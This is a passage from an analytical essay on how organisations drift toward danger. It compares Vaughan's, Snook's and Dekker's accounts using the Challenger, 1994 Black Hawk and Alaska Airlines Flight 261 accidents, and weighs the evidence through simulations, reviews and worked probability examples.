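The figures are invented, but experimenters have seen people put in less effort when working with others. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* reviews studies in which people verified the decisions of an automated system in a chemical plant. Each person checked fewer decisions when working in a pair, and in one study a pair together checked about as many as one person alone. Two aviation studies found that teams of two detected no more autopilot failures than individuals did. The people in these studies worked side by side, not in sequence. The results suggest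 that adding a second checker can bring no benefit, a less harmful outcome than those in the lower rows of the table.

Human Reliability's *Checking is important for everyday life but can be critical* (2024) describes one such check, in which nurses would hold up a bag of saline for a distant colleague to confirm. Hospital staff called this the "goldfish check" because, from that far away, the colleague could only tell that there were no goldfish in the bag.

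Hounsgaard found a longer chain in Danish health care. A general practitioner read only the headings of scan reports, which saved time for other patients and normally worked. The hospital followed its agreed procedure and put only the main finding about suspected cancer in the heading, leaving out incidental findings, some of which needed action. Doctors at the spine centre had to assess every referral the same day, and they did not normally look at the scan because the hospital and the general practitioner had both checked it. An incidental finding could therefore pass through the whole chain without anyone acting on it, much as in the last row of the table. Hounsgaard presented this as a risk in how the work was organised, not as an account of an accident.

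### Is the principle a truism?

It is well known that people save time, and Baxter considered ETTO an umbrella for similar earlier work and not really a new principle. Patient Safety Solutions' *ETTO’s* (2009), a mostly admiring review, called it "a great concept looking for a useful application". The principle also risks explaining everything, since we can say that efficiency won if an inspector hurries and that thoroughness won if he takes his time.

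Hollnagel's account can be tested by measuring the demands on an inspector before watching what he does. Suppose he can carefully inspect 20 machines a day, and his quota rises from 20 to 30. On Hollnagel's account, he would be careful before the change, hurry after it, and slow down again if the quota fell or the company began to insist on safety. An inspector who just liked saving time would hurry even when the quota was 20, and finish early.

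The principle also implies that people should check less carefully when they know a colleague will check too, and more carefully when that colleague leaves. The experiments with pairs fit the first half of this prediction, but psychologists could already explain and predict the effect without ETTO, as social loafing, the tendency to work less hard in a group. A more distinctive test would be to observe ordinary days for the shortcuts that investigators find after accidents. If those shortcuts were absent from days that ended well, Hollnagel's central thesis would be wrong.

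The thorough choice is not always obvious. *The role of informal dimensions of safety in high-volume organisational routines* compares how eight British general practices handled test results. Some prioritised having the most appropriate clinician handle each result, while others prioritised speed. Speed also mattered for safety, since a patient may need treatment soon. Anyone testing the principle would have to define thoroughness before looking at what the staff do.

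Hounsgaard wrote that six years of working with the rules had helped her predict, when designing a new procedure, how people's work would vary. That is encouraging, but it is one practitioner's judgement of her own predictions. The general principle is close to a truism, but an inspector who hurried as much at 20 machines as at 30 would contradict the version with measured demands and a stopping point.

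### From a single choice to drift

ETTO describes a choice at one moment, while Rasmussen's migration happens over time, and people can make the same trade-off for years without migrating. The saw operator told investigators that he had always pushed the boards with his fingers. He did not drift toward danger over those three months, because he was as close to the blade on the first day as on the last. A shop that cuts its checks every December and restores them every January also trades thoroughness for efficiency, but its safety margin is no smaller after ten years.

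These choices explain drift only if we also assume that a successful shortcut becomes the baseline for the next one. Hollnagel came close to saying this. According to Patient Safety Solutions, he stressed that people doing recurrent work naturally choose the more efficient method as long as their experience makes it seem safe. This explains why they repeat a shortcut, but not why they would take a bigger one.

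An inspector who is supposed to spend 20 minutes on an inspection might cut it by 10 per cent whenever he is busy. If he measures the cut from the written 20 minutes, he spends 18 minutes on every busy day. If he measures it from the last inspection that went well, he spends 18 minutes on the first busy day, 16.2 on the second and about 7 on the tenth. None of the cuts is larger than the first, and he can defend each one by pointing to the previous inspection, which went well.

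Other people can help entrench the new baseline. A planner who sees that inspections take 18 minutes may schedule 18, so the inspector no longer has the other two minutes even on a quiet day. A new colleague learns the 18-minute version under another of Hollnagel's rules, "We always do it in this way here". When either later says the inspection normally works, they mean the 18-minute version.

A baseline can also move back up. After a frightening near miss, the inspector might return to 20 minutes or even take 25. Downward steps will outnumber upward ones only if shortcuts usually succeed and people rarely feel the danger, the same asymmetry Rasmussen relied on. An inspector who reads every item aloud from a printed list may never move his baseline. The premise is therefore a claim about how people in a particular workplace remember what is normal, and testing it requires a record of their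 decisions over several years.

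## How departures from procedure become normal practice

An inspector whose 20-minute check has shrunk to seven minutes may believe that he is doing it the normal way. To find out how that happens in a real organisation, researchers need records of what people did and considered normal over several years, which accident investigators often collect. Three researchers each studied an American accident and reached different accounts of why nobody notices drift. The accidents were the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, the shooting down of two army helicopters over Iraq in 1994 and the crash of Alaska Airlines Flight 261 in 2000.

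### Damaged seals on the space shuttle

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven astronauts. A rubber O-ring that sealed a joint in one of the solid rocket boosters had failed. Engineers had originally predicted that these seals would not be damaged in flight, but according to *Rasmussen and practical drift*, an online guide, they found damage on 14 of the 24 earlier flights.

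The sociologist Diane Vaughan used interviews and an archive of more than 200,000 documents from NASA and its contractors to reconstruct every decision about the boosters from 1977 onwards. She found a process she called the normalization of deviance, in which people come to accept an anomaly after it repeatedly causes no harm. The process followed the same five steps each time. Engineers noticed a sign of danger, officially recorded the increased risk, studied the evidence and officially accepted the risk, and then the shuttle flew. When damage appeared again, they compared it with what they had accepted the last time. The amount of damage they considered normal therefore grew, although nobody had proposed relaxing the standard.

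The engineers had reasons for each decision. Vaughan explains in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998) that because the shuttle was a new design and NASA meant to reuse it, everyone expected to repair something after a flight. The engineers traced each incident to a local cause and fixed it, and the next flights returned without damage. Vaughan adds that most launches had no booster anomalies, which is hard to reconcile with damage on 14 of 24 flights. But there were enough flights without damage in between for each incident to look like a separate problem.

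NASA also had reviewers whose only job was to find flaws in the engineers' analysis. But the shuttle had 60 million parts, and the reviewers depended on what each working group chose to present. Vaughan called this structural secrecy. The division of labour kept outsiders from seeing the trend without anyone having to hide it.

On the evening before the launch, the forecast was for unusual cold, and engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended waiting. Thirty-four people at three sites discussed this by telephone. NASA managers found errors in the engineers' hastily prepared charts and challenged them harshly. Thiokol's managers then left the line to confer, overruled their engineers and came back recommending launch. The people at the other two sites did not know that the engineers still objected, and the engineers did not know that people elsewhere had expected a postponement.

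*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which argues that AI developers are repeating the pattern, describes this as a reversal of the burden of proof. NASA had once required engineers to show that a launch was safe, but now anyone who wanted to stop a launch had to show that it was unsafe, so missing data counted in favour of flying. The engineers had the data they needed, though several said afterwards that they "didn't have the data to convince NASA". Two investigators, neither of them an engineer, later charted booster damage against temperature for all the launches, which nobody in the working group had done, and found a clear correlation. Vaughan thought that NASA was right to demand rigorous numbers from people who wanted to launch, but that the experts' unquantified worries should have been enough to stop a launch.

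### Obeying the rules or calculating the odds

The accepted explanation of the disaster was much simpler. NASA depended on income from satellite companies, so it had to fly often. Its managers supposedly knew the danger, put the schedule first and broke the rules requiring them to report safety concerns to their superiors. Vaughan used an existing term, "amoral calculator", for this kind of manager, who breaks a rule whenever the expected gain exceeds the expected penalty.

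Diane Vaughan examined the three most controversial rule violations that the official commission on the Challenger accident had identified. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes her finding that the supposed violations were "actions completely in accordance with NASA rules". For example, the commission had seen NASA's waivers as a reckless way of setting requirements aside, but granting a waiver was a formal procedure, and the managers had followed it. The "deviance" in Vaughan's phrase "normalization of deviance" therefore refers mainly to the hardware, which behaved in ways its designers had not intended. The people involved followed every required step, which reassured them that their answer was right.

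The two explanations call for different remedies. A heavier penalty may deter someone who is deciding whether to break a rule, but not someone who believes he is following it. Both kinds of manager exist. Ford executives compared in writing the cost of redesigning the Pinto with the cost of the deaths it would otherwise cause. But Vaughan cites a review of 17 cases of misconduct by public bodies that found careful weighing of costs and benefits in only two.

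Her evidence is stronger on rules than on motives. A manager can follow every rule and still knowingly accept a danger to keep to a schedule, and she acknowledges that concern about cost and schedule kept the working group from halting flights for the long tests it needed. She argues that this pressure affected people before they began to reason about a decision, which is hard to establish from documents. Thiokol's managers also overruled a clear objection that night, and habit alone does not easily explain that. But all except one of the company's engineers ended the call expecting more damage, not a catastrophe, so even most of those who had objected did not see the decision as a choice between seven lives and a launch date.

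NASA's later history gives her account some support. Foam had broken off the shuttle's fuel tank on earlier flights without disaster, and staff treated it as a maintenance problem. In 2003 a piece damaged Columbia's heat protection, and the shuttle broke up during re-entry. The accident's investigators saw the same kind of drift that had preceded the Challenger accident 17 years earlier.

### Practical drift over northern Iraq

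NASA changed its standard openly and in writing. Elsewhere, the written rules can stay the same while people gradually stop following them.

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters were patrolling the no-fly zone over northern Iraq under the direction of an airborne radar aircraft. Their pilots mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people aboard, as New World Encyclopedia's *1994 Black Hawk shootdown incident* recounts. Several safeguards should have prevented this. Los Angeles Times' *Elaborate Safety Measures Failed to Avert Disaster* lists a meeting the day before between pilots due to fly in the same area, four means of radio contact, and a visual check of the target. But the day's flight orders contained no details of the helicopters' mission, according to The National Interest's *Tragedy*, so the radar controller passed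 none on and the fighter pilots did not know friendly helicopters were there. The electronic equipment for identifying friendly aircraft also partly failed.

Snook, an army officer who had himself been a victim of friendly fire, studied the case in his book *Friendly Fire* (2000). He explained it by practical drift, "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". His model has four stages:

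1. **Designed.** Planners write rules for the whole operation on the assumption that its units will depend closely on one another.
2. **Engineered.** The units start work under those rules, but on most days they hardly affect each other, so many of the rules seem pointless.
3. **Applied.** Each unit settles into whatever gets its own job done, and newcomers learn that version.
4. **Failed.** An unusual situation makes the units depend on each other again. Each follows its own habits and assumes that the others still follow the written rules.

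Suppose two firms share a loading yard, one by day and the other by night. A rule requires each to record what it leaves on the ground. Because they never meet, both stop keeping the record, and for three years nothing goes wrong. Then a night lorry arrives late, at eight in the morning, and its driver reverses into a space, assuming the day crew would have marked it if it were occupied. Each firm knows that it has stopped keeping the record, but not that the other has too.

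Snook wrote that habitual departures from procedure become "legitimized through unremarkable repetition". Many of them deserve to be accepted, and Hollnagel thought that such adjustments are usually a drift to success. In the yard, the gap between procedure and practice mattered only because someone else was relying on the procedure.

In *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, Leveson, Allen and Storey treat the same shootdown as a failure to control safety at each level of the organisation. Their reading is mostly compatible with Snook's. Snook explains why crews stopped following the procedure, while a study of control examines why nobody above them noticed and brought them back to it.

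### Alaska Airlines Flight 261

Flight 261 crashed into the Pacific off California on 31 January 2000, killing all 88 people aboard. On this type of aircraft, an MD-83, a motor tilts the horizontal part of the tail by turning a long screw inside a nut. The threads of the nut carry the load, and nothing else can carry it if they wear away. The airline relied on two kinds of maintenance to protect the threads: greasing the screw and, less often, an end play check, which measures wear by how far the screw can move inside the nut.

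In *Why we need new accident models*, Dekker used the crash to explain drift into failure, his term for drift that involves a whole system of organisations. The aircraft's manufacturer, the airline, the regulator and their many joint committees all took part. The table shows how the airline's intervals changed. It draws on findings by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, many of which appear in its *Safety Recommendation* (2003). A, B and C stand for packages of routine maintenance, from most to least frequent.

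| Task | Year | Interval in flight hours | Change | How it came about | Justification on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greasing | 1985 | 700 | – | Every second B check | – |
| Greasing | 1987 | 500 | −29% | Every B check | – |
| Greasing | 1988 | 1,000 | +100% | B checks abolished; now every eighth A check | None found |
| Greasing | 1991 | 1,200 | +20% | A checks moved from 125 to 150 hours | None found |
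| Greasing | 1994 | 1,600 | +33% | A checks moved to 200 hours | None found |
| Greasing | 1996 | about 2,550 | +59% | Every eight months, with no limit on hours | Manufacturer's new recommendation of 3,600 hours |
| End play check | 1985 | 5,000 | – | Every second C check | Part of the original approved programme |
| End play check | 1988 | about 6,400 | +28% | C checks moved to every 13 months | None found |
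| End play check | 1996 | about 9,550 | +49% | C checks moved to every 15 months | Maintenance records of five sample aircraft |

Dekker's version differs in two places. He gives the 1987 greasing interval as 1,000 hours, but the airline had shortened it to 500. He also says the end play check interval grew from 2,500 hours, but the NTSB found that Alaska had always done this check at every second C check, which meant every 5,000 hours in 1985. With those corrections, the greasing interval still grew fivefold in nine years and the end play interval nearly doubled.

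Under the airline's own rules, in a programme that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the regulator, authorised in 1995, Alaska needed FAA approval to lengthen a routine check interval by more than 10 per cent. Because the limit applied to the current interval, eight successive increases of 10 per cent could have more than doubled it without approval, provided that the airline had data to justify them. In 1991 and 1994, it seems that nobody had to make a decision about the screw, because the instruction to grease it at every eighth A check stayed the same while the A checks were spaced further apart.

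The manufacturer's 1964 design documents specified greasing every 300 to 350 hours, and its first maintenance guidance allowed 600 to 900. The industry committee that arrived at the new figure of 3,600 hours did not consider the earlier guidance, and the manufacturer's design engineers did not know about the change. Alaska's interval of 2,550 hours looked cautious compared with the committee's figure, but it was seven or eight times as long as the design documents specified.

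The NTSB found no justification for the changes of 1988, 1991 and 1994, so we cannot know what comparison people had in mind when they made them. The steps were larger than Dekker's "small, incremental steps" suggests, and one doubled the interval. They probably looked small because most of them were formally changes to the timing of a general maintenance visit.

### Was the drift visible at the time?

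Dekker's statement that "no rules were violated, no laws broken" fits the 1996 extensions, which the FAA had accepted, but it goes too far as a description of the airline's maintenance in general. In 1997 Alaska switched to a different grease although the internal form lacked required signatures, and managers could not explain afterwards how this had happened.

He is more persuasive about why incident reports revealed nothing. Mechanics often greased the screw at night, outdoors, from the basket of a lift truck. They reached in through openings so small that a hand blocked the view. The manufacturer estimated that the job took about four and a half hours of work, but the mechanic who last did it on this aircraft thought it took about an hour. Mechanics would not report any of this as an incident, because the job had always been like this for them.

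Dekker thought that investigators easily find deficiencies after a crash that people inside the system could not have recognised beforehand. The NTSB was more severe. Its acting chairwoman said the FAA had "failed miserably", according to The Seattle Times' *NTSB blames Alaska, FAA in Flight 261 crash* (2002), and the Board found that the FAA's surveillance of the airline had been deficient for at least several years. The NTSB has the better case on the greasing intervals. In 1991 the manufacturer wrote to airlines repeating its recommendation to grease every 600 hours, and Alaska's maintenance department received the letter. The airline was by then greasing every 1,200 hours, and it lengthened the interval twice more. Anyone with that letter and the current schedule could have seen the difference at the time.

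### How to tell the three accounts apart

| | Vaughan | Snook | Dekker |
|---|---|---|---|
| What moves | The official standard | Local practice, while the written rule stays put | Standards, practice and oversight in several organisations |
| Do people follow current rules? | Yes | Increasingly not | Mostly, because the rules move too |
| Who could have seen it | An outsider with the whole series of past decisions | Someone who watched the work with the procedure in hand | Someone who compared current figures with the original design |
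| Evidence for it | Written approvals, each accepting more than the last | An old procedure and observed work that no longer matches it | Linked changes at manufacturer, operator and regulator |

An auditor who checks whether staff follow current rules would catch only Snook's kind of drift. The auditor would have found the missing wire count at Clapham Junction, because British Rail still required it, but would have accepted NASA's waivers and Alaska Airlines' greasing schedule. Catching those would require comparing the current rules with earlier ones and checking what evidence justified each change.

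A single accident can fit more than one account. Alaska's lengthening intervals resemble NASA's growing tolerance for damaged seals, because someone with authority accepted each change. The hour-long greasing looks more like practical drift, because mechanics were doing less of the job while the instructions stayed the same. Dekker's account adds how organisations influence each other, as when the airline used the manufacturer's recommendation to justify its decision. This account is also the hardest to disprove, because an investigator can find changes in several organisations before almost any accident. To support it, the investigator would need to show that the organisations influenced each other and that the accident would have been less likely without that influence.

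Amoral calculation would leave different evidence. An investigator would look for signs that people knew the danger was serious and either wrote down what they stood to gain by accepting it or hid it from those who could have stopped the work. The lack of such a document does not clear anyone, since people rarely record their worst reasons. But we would not expect people who thought they had something to hide to leave a long series of open, signed approvals like those at NASA.

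### When past success is evidence of safety

People in all three cases had a record of harmless outcomes. Dekker was right that empirical success "is not proof of safety", but it can be evidence of safety, and sometimes strong evidence. How strong depends on what would have happened if the work had been dangerous.

If every shuttle flight had carried the same risk of disaster, NASA's 24 safe flights would have all but ruled out a risk of one in three. With a risk of one in nine, there would still have been a 6 per cent chance of 24 safe flights in a row, and with a risk of one in 20, a 29 per cent chance. NASA therefore could not tell from this record whether the shuttle was safe or would kill its crew about once every 20 flights.

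A longer record helps only if a fault would have shown up in it. Suppose a hospital's printer gets one medicine label in 100 wrong. A clerk is supposed to check every label and catches 90 per cent of the errors. A nurse then catches 99 per cent of the errors that reach her. After 1,000 labels, no wrong label has reached a patient, and a manager concludes that the clerk is still checking.

| | Chance of a clean record if the clerk checks | Chance if he has stopped | How strongly the record favours checking |
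|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse also checks | 99.0% | 90.5% | 1.1 to 1 |
| No nurse | 37% | 0.004% | about 8,500 to 1 |

While the nurse is in place, the manager can learn almost nothing about the clerk from the clean record, because her checks would hide the loss of his, as in Rasmussen's model. Without her, the same record would be overwhelming evidence that he was doing his job. The manager could get nearly as good evidence, without exposing patients to errors, by asking the nurse how many errors she had found. She should have found about one if the clerk is checking and about ten if he has stopped.

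On the MD-83, the end play check was supposed to catch excess wear caused by poor greasing. At the last such check on the accident aircraft, in September 1997, mechanics first measured 0.040 inches of play, the permitted limit, and planned to replace the nut. They measured again, got 0.033 inches, and released the aircraft. At the wear rate expected with proper greasing, 0.001 inches per 1,000 hours, the play would have grown by only about 0.009 inches in the nearly 9,000 hours the aircraft flew before the crash. But according to Dekker, the screw may have gone more than 5,000 hours without fresh grease. A single missed greasing on an eight-month schedule would have been enough to cause this, whereas on the 1987 schedule it would have left the screw without fresh grease for only 1,000 hours.

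Past success is also evidence of safety only if it came from conditions like those ahead. NASA had no experience of launching in cold like that of 28 January. Alaska had very little experience with its new 30-month end play interval, because the crash came 45 months after the extension, before any aircraft could complete two intervals. The airline had justified the extension with records from five aircraft that had flown under the old schedule. It gave two other greasing jobs shorter intervals because those records showed that mechanics had found defects there. The records apparently contained no significant history of trouble with the screw, and the airline extended the interval for its check along with the rest of the schedule. The NTSB objected that an absence of maintenance history should not normally justify doing a critical task less often.

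Direct measurements of wear are much more informative than a record of safe landings. After the crash on 31 January 2000, airlines inspected their aircraft of this type, and The Seattle Times' *Many airlines lubricated jackscrews more often than Alaska* (2000) compared the results. Alaska had reportable problems on six of its 34 aircraft, five of which failed the wear test. US Airways, which greased at the same interval of 2,500 hours, had none on its 62 aircraft. If the two fleets had been equally prone to trouble, all six problems would have fallen in Alaska's by chance only about once in 700 times. The interval alone therefore cannot explain the wear, and Alaska's mechanics may have greased less thoroughly. Before the inspections, US Airways' only evidence that its greasing was adequate was that none of its aircraft had crashed for this reason, and Alaska had the same evidence until its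 own crash.

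## How well the drift accounts are supported

Most of the evidence for drift comes from accident investigations. Researchers have also used simulations to test whether the reasoning behind the idea is consistent, and studies of ordinary work to test whether drift happens, but there is less evidence than the number of papers suggests.

### What simulations can show

An argument about several interacting pressures can be wrong even if every step sounds right, because few people can work out in their heads what the pressures will do over ten years. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* tests the drift argument using system dynamics, a simulation method in which quantities build up or drain away and affect each other's rates of change. The simulated organisation is under pressure to improve its performance, and its limit of acceptable performance can drift until the organisation is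 operating close to the margin. In a variety of scenarios, the simulations reproduced the behaviour that Rasmussen and others had described. They also pointed to some ways of improving safety.

This result is useful because the simulated organisation could have settled far from danger, in which case Rasmussen's premises would not have led to his conclusion. But it cannot show that real organisations behave this way, because the modellers built the pressures into the simulation.

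The equations behind another simulation, *When operators and regulators fall into a confidence trap*, show how much depends on such assumptions. The model follows a type of aircraft, a chemical plant or some other hazardous technology over its lifetime, using 43 parameters and five feedback loops:

1. Early failures teach engineers how to improve the safety standards, so common failures become rarer.
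2. As failures become rarer, the regulator trusts the operator more and agrees to reduce the measures that limit the harm from a disaster.
3. The operator pursues productivity at the expense of safety.
4. With few failures to learn from, the industry seldom revises its standards, which become less relevant as materials and uses change.
5. A disaster, or an outcry started by whistleblowers, makes people see the risk again and re-examine their practices.

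Drift enters the third loop as an assumption:

- Yearly loss of safety = (target productivity − actual productivity) / target productivity × current safety level / drift time

In the model, an operator whose productivity is 10 per cent below target loses 2 per cent of its safety level a year if the drift time is five years. The loss would stop if productivity reached the target and managers did not then raise it. A second flow pulls the operator back toward the industry's standard, and the modeller chooses the speed of both flows. If the standard and productivity stay constant, the safety level settles at 91 per cent of the standard when the pull back is as fast as the drift, and at 67 per cent when the pull back is five times slower.

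A disaster occurs in the model when the likelihood of a disastrous event exceeds the capacity to prevent one. That likelihood gradually approaches the gap between actual and perfect safety, where actual safety is the quality of the standards multiplied by the operator's compliance with them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that quality and compliance both start at 0.9, where 1 is perfect. Safety is then 0.81 and the gap is 0.19. If quality later falls to 0.8 and compliance to 0.7, the gap grows to 0.44. A prevention capacity of 0.48 would still be enough, but a capacity that a trusting regulator had let shrink to 0.30 would not. Since 0.30 would have covered the original gap, the disaster in this example requires both the drift and the regulator's trust.

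Simulations could be stronger evidence if modellers set the parameters from an organisation's early records and then predicted its later ones. *Modelling and simulation of complex sociotechnical systems* lists seven simulation models for safety, found through a search that was not comprehensive. Some are used to develop a general theory. Another is used to analyse the 1992 explosion at the Westray mine in Canada, so its modeller already knew the outcome.

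### What researchers have found in the field

Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues (2023) conducted the broadest survey of the field evidence, *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance*. In February 2021 they searched four databases for papers on the normalization of deviance or of risk and got 147 results. They kept 33 that dealt with safety in high-risk industries such as health care, oil and gas, and rail.

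From these papers they built a framework with seven components. People under production pressure depart from procedure, suffer no bad consequences, come to regard the risk as normal, and depart a little further. Leadership, culture and the design of procedures influence every stage. A prompt response to a near miss can break the cycle. All seven components appeared across the main industrial sectors, which suggests that the idea applies well beyond the space shuttle. But the researchers drew the links between components from links that the papers reported, and many of those papers contain no data. Sorting the 33 by the kind of evidence that Sedlar and colleagues list for each gives these totals:

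| Main evidence | Papers |
|---|---|
| Case studies, incident reports or malpractice claims | 14 |
| Conceptual argument | 13 |
| Interviews with people at work, or observation of them | 4 |
| Reviews of other literature | 2 |

None of the descriptions mentions measuring a safety margin repeatedly over time. The reviewers did not grade the papers for quality, because the usual tools for that do not suit conceptual papers or case studies. They treated a paper's presence in the databases as sufficient. They also left out 20 papers whose full text they could not get.

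The search terms also limit what we can learn from the review. A study of a refinery that kept to its procedures for twenty years would be unlikely to mention the normalization of deviance, so this search would probably miss it. We can therefore learn from the review how researchers use the idea, but not how often organisations drift. The meaning of the term has also changed. In the reviewers' framework the process begins when people repeatedly depart from procedure, whereas Vaughan found that NASA's managers had followed theirs. Some of the reviewed papers are really evidence for what Snook called practical drift.

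The studies of people at work are more informative, though small. Researchers who observed and interviewed Australian train drivers found that the drivers had gradually changed how they interpreted signals so that trains could move faster, which made trains more likely to pass a stop signal. In interviews with 28 people in aviation, experienced pilots described getting used to flying in bad weather, and they took more risks than less experienced colleagues. We would expect this if pilots become less cautious after flying in bad weather without harm. But experienced pilots may also be better at flying in bad weather, in which case the difference in risk is smaller than it appears.

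One study did follow a record forward in time. Dillon and three co-authors, whose work Sedlar and colleagues describe, plotted the anomalies that NASA reported on shuttle missions before and after each of the two disasters. NASA reported far more anomalies on early missions than on the later ones leading up to the accidents. Dillon's group thought that staff had stopped seeing some anomalies as worth reporting. However, reports would also have fallen if engineers were steadily fixing problems, as they do in the first loop of the confidence trap model.

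Separating the two explanations requires a measure that does not depend on what people choose to report. O-ring damage comes close, because engineers could examine the seals after a flight. They found erosion on five of the first 14 flights and nine of the last ten before Challenger. If damage had been equally likely on every flight, the chance of at least nine of the 14 damaged flights falling in the last ten would have been about 1 in 90. That figure slightly overstates the evidence, because somebody chose the last ten flights after the event, but engineers had clearly not solved this problem. For the other anomalies, the falling number of reports is consistent with either explanation.

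### Accidents as a biased sample

Critics can object that researchers chose most of their cases because they ended in disaster. An investigator who studies only companies that had accidents cannot know how many others behaved the same way without having one.

Suppose 1,000 companies run similar plants, ten have a serious accident, and investigators find drift at nine of the ten. This is evidence that drift contributes to accidents only if drift is less common at the other 990 companies, which nobody investigated.

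| Companies that drifted, out of 1,000 | Accident rate among them | Accident rate among the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 3% | 0.14% |
| 900 | 1% | 1% |

Suppose ten of 1,000 companies had accidents, and nine of those ten had drifted. If 300 of the 1,000 companies drifted, those that did were 21 times as likely to have an accident as those that didn't, but if 900 drifted, the two groups were equally likely to have one. Investigators would write the same ten reports in either case, so accident reports alone can't show whether drift makes accidents more likely.

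Defenders can reply that a case study is meant to show how something happens, which does not require a large sample. They can also point to research that did not start from accidents, such as *On the Edge*, which examines the causes and consequences of drift within a safety border in nuclear power. In that study, organisations near the edge often began to change only when outsiders demanded it after a painful public incident. Once they recognised their problems, they dismissed staff, hired consultants and copied other organisations' best practices. Researchers have therefore observed drift that did not end in catastrophe, along with efforts to reverse it.

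This reply creates a new difficulty, though, because the more drift researchers find in organisations that have had no accident, the less an investigator explains by finding it in one that has. US Airways greased its jackscrews as seldom as Alaska Airlines did but had no reportable wear. Dekker accepts that drift is everywhere, arguing that accidents come from normal people doing normal work and that no system is immune to scarcity and competition. If he is right, knowing that an airline is drifting does little to help us predict whether it will be the next to crash. We would also need to know how far it had drifted compared with other airlines, which investigators of a single accident rarely find out.

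### Paths that only hindsight can see

An investigator who knows which part failed can pick out the decisions that affected it and ignore the rest. If an airline revised the interval for each of 400 maintenance tasks five times, and each revision was as likely to shorten the interval as to lengthen it, about a dozen tasks would have their intervals lengthened all five times by chance. The parts those tasks cover would be among the most likely to fail, because mechanics would check them least often. After a crash, the investigator would find five extensions in a row and might well call them drift, although the airline had no tendency to do less maintenance.

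This objection applies less to the Alaska record than to most. Several of the extensions came from scheduling whole maintenance visits further apart, so the direction of change would have been the same whichever part later broke. NASA also left a dated record of its changing standards. Staff had seen foam come off the shuttle's fuel tank on at least 30 earlier missions, and months before the loss of Columbia they downgraded foam loss from an in-flight anomaly to a less serious "action item".

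Records like these show that the steps happened and went in one direction, but not that anyone at the time could have distinguished them from everything else that was changing. Critics of drift can accept Dekker's view that insiders could not easily have seen the danger and still ask how many equally steady trends in the same archives were not followed by an accident. An investigator could find out by choosing 20 other maintenance tasks at random and tracing their intervals over the same years. If most of those intervals had grown as much as the one for the part that failed, the airline was doing less maintenance overall, but the growth would not explain why this part failed and the others did not.

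### Margins that nobody can measure directly

Cook and Rasmussen thought that only an accident can show clearly where the safety boundary is. If they were right, the theory is hard to test, because nobody can confirm that an organisation is close to the boundary before it has an accident, and anyone can say afterwards that it must have been.

Engineers can often measure part of the safety margin, as with the end play check on the MD-83. Dekker reports that nobody required mechanics to record these measurements or track them over time, and that the manufacturer showed no interest in seeing them. Records for a whole fleet could have shown this margin shrinking.

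The measurements would have needed careful handling, because the results varied widely. Alaska had only one device for holding the screw during the check, which it had made itself to dimensions nowhere near the manufacturer's specification. Two readings taken within six days on the accident aircraft differed by as much as the wear expected from about 7,000 hours of flying, so a single reading could not have shown whether the screw was wearing too fast. Averaging readings from many aircraft tends to cancel out random errors, but a badly made device could still make all the readings too high or too low.

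Incident counts are a poor substitute for measuring drift directly. Dekker thinks that accidents in very safe industries usually come from ordinary work, without any serious incident beforehand. That may be true, but if both many incidents and few incidents fit his theory, then incident reports, the evidence most organisations already collect, cannot count against it. This objection is strongest where nobody has proposed another way to measure drift.

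Even a perfect wear measurement would cover only one safeguard. The distance to the boundary also depends on whether mechanics grease the screw properly and whether anyone acts on a bad reading. A researcher can measure the safeguards separately and check whether several are weakening together, without claiming to know exactly where the boundary is.

### Industries that became safer

U.S. airlines have competed on fares since the government deregulated the industry in 1978, and flying has become much safer over that time. This is hard to explain if competition pushes everyone toward danger.

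Accident risk can fall despite drift, partly because other things change as well. Suppose better equipment and training reduce the risk of an accident by 5 per cent a year, while drift increases it by 3 per cent a year. After 20 years, the risk would be about 35 per cent lower than at the start, but without drift it would have been 64 per cent lower. People in the industry would see a steadily improving record, even though drift had made the risk 80 per cent higher than it would have been otherwise.

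The review by Sedlar and colleagues offers some support for the drift accounts. Several of the papers it covers argue that when an organisation adds a safeguard, people treat the problem as solved and feel freer to take shortcuts elsewhere, so part of the improvement goes into working faster. However, those papers are mostly conceptual and do not measure how much of the benefit is lost, which could be most of it or almost none.

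The reply also makes the theory harder to test, because anyone can attribute an industry's good safety record to strong counter-gradients and a bad one to weak counter-gradients. To avoid this, the theory's defenders would have to estimate the strength of those pressures before looking at the record, for instance by counting inspections or estimating how many customers an airline would lose after a crash. Competition can itself be a counter-gradient, since passengers will avoid an airline they think is dangerous and an aircraft grounded by a preventable fault earns nothing.

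Aviation's safety record refutes the strongest version of the claim, that efficiency pressure always makes an industry more dangerous over time. The pressure may still make an industry more dangerous than it would otherwise have been, but this weaker claim is harder to test because we cannot observe the same industry without the pressure.

### Losses of margin that somebody chose

Some losses of margin were open decisions. Townsend's managers refused to fit the light on the ferry's bridge. In 1996 Alaska Airlines put its greasing on an eight-month schedule with no limit on flight hours. Sedlar and colleagues quote an account of a senior manager who pressed his staff so hard for output that "numerous decisions were evident that put safety behind economics". It is not obvious what "drift" adds in such cases. If the manager knew how much danger he was accepting, the older idea of the amoral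 calculator would explain his conduct better.

The usual reply is that each decision concerned only one part of the risk, and nobody decided to accept the total. This fits the refusal of the bridge light. But hardly anyone considers the total risk of a large organisation, so if drift means only that nobody did, almost every industrial accident will count as drift. The reply has some merit only if the people involved would have decided differently had they known what the others were doing. An investigator can ask them whether they would have.

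An open decision at the top can also start a drift further down. In the case of the demanding manager, the staff saw that output came first and came to feel that nothing much could happen to them, and some began to use workarounds. Both explanations therefore apply at this plant, the open decision to the manager and drift to the staff. A new manager could withdraw the original instructions in a day, but the workarounds might continue.

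Heimann's paper in the review describes a case that is harder to classify. Organisations that handle dangerous technology usually start out very cautious. When few accidents follow, managers begin to worry more about paying for unnecessary precautions, and they remove some. This is deliberate and may be sensible, since some precautions are unnecessary. It becomes drift when managers keep using the lack of accidents to justify further cuts, without checking whether the precautions they have already removed were what prevented accidents.

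### What a fair test would need

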